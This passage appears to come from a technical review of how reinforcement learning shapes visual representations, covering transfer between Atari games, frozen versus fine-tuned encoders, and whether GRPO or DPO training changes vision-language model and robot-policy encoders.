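Transfer between games is a harder test. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal and colleagues tested whether DQN's tendency to group equivalent states would help transfer more than PPO's tendency to group states by action. They trained agents on one game for 10 million steps, replaced the heads, and continued training the whole network on another game for 20 million steps. The table compares their scores, averaged over three seeds, with those of agents that had not trained on an earlier game.

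| Earlier game | New game | DQN: without → with | PPO: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

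DQN scored higher after training on an earlier game in five of the six pairs, and PPO in only one. But one of DQN's gains was negligible, and only the gain from Space Invaders to Breakout was larger than the standard deviations of the scores. Three seeds are too few to tell whether the other differences are real.

The exception is DQN's large loss from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues note that Space Invaders is roughly symmetric left to right, whereas Pong is roughly symmetric top to bottom. Breakout shares the left-right symmetry of Space Invaders, which would explain why transfer was best between those two games. By the same argument, transfer between Breakout and Pong should also be poor, but DQN gained slightly in both directions.

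The benefit also depended on switching games early. When agents first trained on the old game for 200 million steps, that training mostly made no difference to their performance on the new game or hurt it, which the researchers suspect was due to lost plasticity. They describe the link between grouping equivalent states and transfer as a correlation. A direct test of causation would be to add a loss that makes PPO group equivalent states and measure whether its transfer improves.

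### Freezing or fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues froze their encoders, while Halvagal and colleagues kept training theirs, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (Arnold and Sha, 2023) directly compared freezing with fine-tuning.

The simplest task was a game in which a block must jump over an obstacle, and the best policy is to jump exactly 14 pixels before it. An encoder was pretrained with PPO on 70 obstacle positions and transferred to 70 others. Agents using the frozen encoder did much worse than agents trained from scratch. Yet a linear probe could recover the distance to the obstacle from the frozen features to within about a pixel, and another could predict the correct action every time.

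The frozen features therefore contained the information, and even a linear head could in principle have used it, but they were not arranged in a way that made the policy easy to learn. Arnold and Sha took each state's five nearest neighbours in the representation and measured what share had the same best action. It was 83% for a random encoder, 91% for the frozen one and 99% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned features were also more robust to slight image rotations.

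Freezing the encoder didn't help when the task for a simulated body changed from walking to running either. A frozen encoder did beat learning from scratch when agents navigated realistic indoor scenes, but that encoder had learned to classify photographs and had never trained on reward. Fine-tuning it was no better, and the best learning rate for the encoder was the smallest one tried, which left it almost frozen.

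Freezing part of the encoder worked best. Its early layers predicted action values equally well before and after fine-tuning, and freezing them did not reduce performance. In the indoor scenes, freezing the early layers and training the rest clearly beat both alternatives. Results improved further when Arnold and Sha added a loss that trains the policy to choose the same actions for two altered copies of an image.

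Later work mostly supports freezing the encoder when the appearance of the world will change. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), PPO agents that trained their own encoders succeeded in 29% of trials after their surroundings changed in appearance. Agents that used DINOv2, a frozen encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs, succeeded in 65%. However, two other frozen encoders did worse than PPO's own under a different appearance change, so the choice of encoder mattered. *SegDAC* (2025) reports that encoders trained from scratch with reward can easily overfit the training environment. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) trains robot policies with PPO in simulation on a frozen encoder, partly so that its features don't specialise in simulated images.

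The evidence for fine-tuning comes mainly from robot policies that have to be precise. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that freezing DINOv2 reduced success on a set of manipulation tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%, no better than training an encoder from scratch. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) found that freezing the image encoder of a vision-language model cut its success at robot tasks by 40%. Such policies usually learn from recorded demonstrations, which provide a much less noisy training signal than reward, so fine-tuning may be safer for them than for a reinforcement learning agent.

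Small, conservative updates to the image encoder may be a reasonable compromise. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that they worked best when there was little data for a new task, especially if a robot hand had to place an object precisely.

### When value information helps

These results seem to disagree about value information. DQN learns values and transferred better between Atari games, but a critic's features hold a lot of information about the level, which can harm an actor in new scenes. Garcin and colleagues split value information into two parts:

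I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [ I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V) ]

The first part is the information the features carry about value within any given level. The part in brackets is specific to levels. Suppose there are two equally common levels and the features determine the value exactly.

| Values in level A | Values in level B | Total value information | Within a level | Specific to levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
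| 9 or 5, depending on the distance to the goal | 9 or 5, depending on the distance to the goal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always 9 | Always 5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The total is the same in both cases. In the first, the features measure distance to the goal, which is useful in any level. In the second, they only identify the level, so an actor that relies on them has learned nothing it can use in other levels.

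An ordinary Atari game has only one level in this sense, so the features can't encode level identity. DQN has to learn value from the state of play, such as where the ball is, and some of what it learns may be useful in another game. In Procgen, the features mix value information from level identity and the state of play, and the training data determines how much of each they contain.

This also explains why PPO improves when its actor stops learning from value errors, while PPG improves by training its actor to predict values. PPG trains the actor this way on much larger batches, collected over many rounds of play. When Garcin and colleagues changed the batch size, PPG's actor encoded more value information and PPG performed better only when batches were large and varied. A cue that identifies one level helps little in predicting values across such a batch, so training favors features that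 work across levels.

Training the actor to predict what happens next followed the same pattern. It improved PPG and its variant DCPG, which use large batches, but not PPO. Randomly altering the training images, which adds variety directly, helped all three. Garcin and colleagues therefore suggest that an actor benefits from learning whatever stays true across levels, and that whether this concerns values or the game's dynamics matters less.

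## Does training with reward change how a vision-language model sees?

Training with reward can change how a vision-language model (VLM) represents images, but the changes measured so far are small. A VLM is a language model joined to an image encoder, which has usually been trained on a very large number of images before training with reward begins. Larger changes have appeared in the language model, which gets better at using the information the encoder already provides. Few studies have measured the encoder directly, and the two main ones seem at first to disagree.

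### How a VLM differs from a game-playing agent

A VLM has three parts. The encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network, the *projector*, converts these vectors into *image tokens*, which the language model can take as input. The language model processes them together with *text tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. If the VLM acts as an agent, its answer names an action, such as "left".

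In a game-playing agent, the error reaches the encoder through a small head, whereas in a VLM it first passes back through dozens of language-model layers, any of which can change instead of the encoder. The VLM's encoder also has much less to learn than one that starts from random weights.

### Learning from examples, rewards and preferences

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given answer. For an image I, a question q and an answer y, the loss is

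L_SFT = −log π(y | I, q)

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) uses reward instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage is

Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful answers have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely, much as PPO does. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO has no critic, so the encoder receives no gradient from value errors.

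*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Its loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(m)

m = β [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ]

π₀ is the model before this training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, m is 0, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

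In DPO, the model receives no reward and does not learn from its own answers, so DPO lacks the feedback loop in which an agent's behaviour determines its training data. Some researchers still call it reinforcement learning.

### Evidence that the encoder changes

The main evidence comes from Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, where "MLLM" means a vision-language model. They joined language models of several sizes to existing image encoders and trained all the parts on 3.2 million supervised examples. They then trained one copy further with SFT and another with DPO, using the same 20,000 images and questions. SFT used only the preferred answer to each question, while DPO also used the rejected one.

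Song and colleagues also tested the encoders, with their projectors, after detaching them from the language models. They fitted linear probes to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. In two combinations of encoder and language model, accuracy was 1.8 and 2.0 percentage points higher after DPO than after SFT. DPO also did better when a small network labeled what each patch of an image showed.

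The researchers also mapped the gradients that reached the encoder's output. With DPO, the largest gradients lay mostly on the part of the image the question was about, while with SFT they were more scattered. When the task was to describe the whole image, both methods spread the gradients widely. These maps show individual examples, but the DPO formula suggests why the pattern might be general.

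An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In one example, both answers begin by confirming that there are curtains on the window, then describe the curtains differently. The terms for the shared opening are identical, so they cancel when DPO subtracts one answer's log-probability from the other's. Only the tokens from the first difference onwards produce a gradient, whereas SFT trains on the opening too. In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so an opening shared by every answer also largely cancels out.

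The probe comparison does not show whether DPO improved the encoder or SFT damaged it. However, when Song and colleagues increased the number of training examples, probe accuracy rose with DPO but not with SFT, which is some evidence that DPO improved the encoder.

They also tested how useful each encoder was to a new language model by freezing the encoder, attaching it to the model, and training the rest of the VLM. The table gives the average score on 16 benchmarks.

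| Encoder | Original | After training that ended with SFT | After training that ended with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 1, 400 million weights | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP 2, 400 million weights | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2, 1 billion weights | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Training improved the encoders, but more than half of each improvement also appeared without DPO. Both trained versions had first learned from about three million supervised examples. Using DPO instead of SFT in the final stage added 1.0 to 1.3 points.

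The size of the language model seems to matter more. After DPO, an encoder trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than one trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Song and colleagues suggest that larger language models give the encoder more informative gradients.

GRPO, like DPO, showed an advantage over SFT. In a later experiment on a ready-made VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the encoder scored 53.9% on ImageNet after GRPO and 52.0% after SFT.

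### Evidence that the language model changes more

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained the same VLM with GRPO in four environments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. In EzPoints, it combines two cards to make 12. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and in Navigation, it searches for objects in simulated rooms. Over 150 training steps, the success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake, from 1.6% to 81.3% in EzPoints and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban.

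The researchers also asked the model simple questions about single images, such as how many holes a FrozenLake map contained. GRPO improved its accuracy on these questions by up to about 11 points, while SFT on 2,400 expert demonstrations per environment didn't improve it.

To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to answer the same questions from three places in the model, at 11 stages of training. Each probe was a small two-layer network.

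| Where the probe reads | FrozenLake: number of holes | Sokoban: number of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 66–69% throughout | 21–24% throughout |
| Middle of the language model | 80.6% → 93.3% at its peak | 47.9% → 63.6% |
| Last layer of the language model | 80.6% → 85.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |

Probe scores stayed flat in the encoder but rose in the language model, mostly early in training. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, showed the same pattern in FrozenLake. In EzPoints, the encoder probe was almost perfect from the start, so it had little room to improve.

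Before GRPO, the model answered the hole-counting question correctly 29% of the time, but a probe could read the answer from its middle layer 81% of the time. The model therefore already encoded much of the information but didn't use it well.

The table also shows a weakness in the encoder probe. The language model learns about the image only from the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain all the visual information that the later probes recover. In Sokoban, the encoder probe did little better than the 14% expected from guessing among seven possible answers, while the probe halfway through the untrained language model reached 48%. The encoder probe missed information that was in the encoder's output, so it may also have missed changes in that information.

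### Attention to the image

When a language model processes a token, it takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, using weights called *attention*. Zhang and colleagues measured the average attention an image token receives, relative to the average over all tokens. GRPO training raised this ratio from 0.340 to 0.358 and lowered the ratio for text tokens from 2.70 to 2.66. If every token is either image or text, these ratios imply that image tokens made up about 72% of the input but received only about 24% of the attention before training and 26% afterwards.

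To test whether attention matters, the researchers added a fixed amount λ to the attention score of every image token in the untrained model. This multiplies each image token's weight relative to the text tokens by e^λ, while the ratios between image tokens stay the same. The table shows the model's accuracy on single-image questions.

| Where the bias was added | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
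|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| Image tokens, later layers | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| Image tokens, earlier layers | 31.7% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 79.0% |
| Text tokens, later layers | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |

Extra attention to the image in the later layers helped in every environment, but only by two images out of 180 in EzPoints and four out of 140 in Sokoban. The gain was largest in FrozenLake, where extra attention to the text made the model worse.

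The experiment shows that greater attention to the image can improve answers without any change to the encoder, but not that the small shift under GRPO caused most of the gain. Even the smallest nonzero bias the researchers tried, 0.25, would raise a 24% share of attention to about 29%, a larger change than the average under GRPO. The researchers also didn't test whether the bias helps the agent complete its tasks, which requires planning as well as accurate vision.

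### Changes within the language model

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found a similar increase in attention in three VLMs trained with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. After the reinforcement learning stage, all three attended more to image tokens while reasoning, mainly in the middle and later layers of the language model.

Their visual ability did not improve as consistently. Li and colleagues measured it by counting the questions that a model answered correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image in its place. After reinforcement learning, this score rose from 44 to 50 in one model but fell from 47 to 42 and from 40 to 35 in the other two.

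A second score measured how often the model solved a maths problem correctly both from the image and from a written description of it. This score rose by 3 to 8 points in all three models. Li and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well visual information enters the model's reasoning, but better mathematical reasoning could also raise the score.

To find out which layers had to change, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning for one model while freezing a third of the language model's layers at a time.

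| Model | Vision | Image and description | Text-only maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| All layers trainable | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

Li and colleagues' clearest result is that the early layers didn't need to change, since freezing them didn't lower performance on any of the three measures. The team concludes that freezing the middle or late layers removes most of the gains, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. With the late layers frozen, the model still gained six of the eight points on the second measure and made the full gain in text-only maths. Freezing the middle layers mainly reduced the vision score. Results on three maths benchmarks with images were mixed, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowered one score from 18.4 to 14.1.

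All these layers belong to the language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder had to change. Training without reward also concentrates changes in the middle layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and SFT both mostly alter a language model's intermediate layers, though reinforcement learning alters fewer weights.

### Why the encoder results differ

Song and colleagues found a change in the encoder that Zhang and colleagues did not, but the two results are compatible. Song and colleagues' difference was only about two points, whereas the language-model probes in Zhang and colleagues' study improved by up to 16. Reward could easily have had a small effect on the encoder and a much larger one on the language model.

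A two-point change would also have been hard to detect in FrozenLake. The probe had only 180 test images, and the encoder's score moved by 3.3 points, or six images, from one stage of training to another. The studies also made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured the change from the original model, while Song and colleagues' ImageNet results compare training with reward to SFT. Both studies would have obtained these results if SFT slightly damaged the encoder and training with reward did not change it.

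Differences in the images and tests could explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues' GRPO experiment used code and training data for locating objects in pictures, and ImageNet tests a wide range of categories. FrozenLake has only a few kinds of square, so training on it may have required little change to the encoder. The choice between DPO and GRPO can't explain the disagreement, because Song and colleagues found nearly the same advantage with GRPO on the model Zhang and colleagues used.

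Unchanged probe scores don't rule out a change in the encoder either, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If training had rotated every vector in the same way, a newly trained probe could have read the answer just as well. Comparing the encoder's weights, or its vectors for the same images, before and after training would detect such a change.

A simpler possibility is that the encoder was frozen. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether GRPO could update it. Song and colleagues list seven public codebases for training VLMs with reinforcement learning, of which four update the encoder and three freeze it. Researchers haven't settled which choice works better, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes earlier comparisons for multimodal language models as mixed.

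Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a VLM on the same rewards, one with a frozen encoder and one with a trainable one. They could then swap encoders between the original and trained models to see how much of the gain transfers with the encoder.

### Can reward fix what the encoder misses?

Reward can in principle change the encoder even if the language model stays fixed. In one experiment, *VisionFoundry* (2026) used GRPO to train only the vision part of an 11-billion-weight VLM and the adapters connecting it to the language model. The paper reports that GRPO maintained or improved performance on visual benchmarks across the models it tested. It doesn't separate the effect of training the encoder from that of training the adapters. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) uses GRPO to adjust only the visual encoder, adapting it to each test image while the model is in use.

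Training with reward also does not always correct a model's poor use of an image. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) trained two VLMs with GRPO on a spatial reasoning task, presenting the same information in three ways.

| Input | 4-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 7.8% → 10.8% | 10.0% → 12.8% |
| Plain image | 1.4% → 0.8% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Image with text symbols drawn on it | 1.4% → 5.2% | 1.2% → 5.8% |

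Rare success is one obstacle. If a model has a 1.4% chance of answering correctly, about 89% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from them under GRPO. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model started at 1.4% with both kinds of image and improved only when the symbols were present. The paper suggests that the symbols presented the task's structure in a form that reward could reinforce. The paper includes no probe of the encoder, so the difficulty could lie there or in how the language model used the encoder's output.

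### Robot policies

Many recent robot policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), add an action network to a VLM and learn first from recorded demonstrations. Some then train with reward in simulation. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines what PPO changes in such policies. It reports that large gains in success may require no change in how the robot sees.

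In π0.5, the action network starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps. Small components called timestep modules indicate the current step by rescaling and shifting the network's internal activations. Their only input is the step number, so at any given step they make the same adjustment regardless of the image or instruction.

Oh and colleagues took policies trained with reward and restored the original weights either in these modules or in the rest of the model. The table gives success rates on four sets of simulated robot tasks.

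| Policy and tasks | Before reward | After reward | Only the timestep modules keep their training | The timestep modules lose their training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
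| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO | 75.6% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

On ManiSkill, the timestep modules alone preserved 97% of π0.5's improvement. The policy still needed the image to choose where to move, but it could use the visual representation it already had. Similarly, subtracting a constant image from the screen made Pong agents with random filters learn far faster, even though the filters stayed the same.

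GR00T N1.5 is an exception because neither set of changes alone preserved much of its gain. Its improvement therefore depended on the two together and could have involved using the image differently. These experiments show that π0.5 could succeed without any change to the encoder, but they don't show whether the encoder changed during training.

Other studies have looked more closely at visual representations in robot policies, but after training on demonstrations rather than with reward. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to compare representations before and after such training. Image representations changed more than text representations in OpenVLA, but less in π0.5. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that OpenVLA's attention became diffuse and noisy after ordinary fine-tuning on actions, instead of staying on the objects named in the instruction. *Not All Features Are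 Created Equal* (2026) compared OpenVLA with a version fine-tuned to produce continuous movements, and found that the two differed mainly in the last third of the language model.

These changes matter for reward training because most methods start from an encoder already trained on demonstrations. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead prepares the encoder with TD learning and a contrastive task involving actions, before the robot starts learning from its own attempts. No published study appears to have measured the image encoder of a VLM-based robot policy before and after training with reward. Researchers could do this by applying Shi and colleagues' CKA comparison to copies of the encoder saved at both stages.
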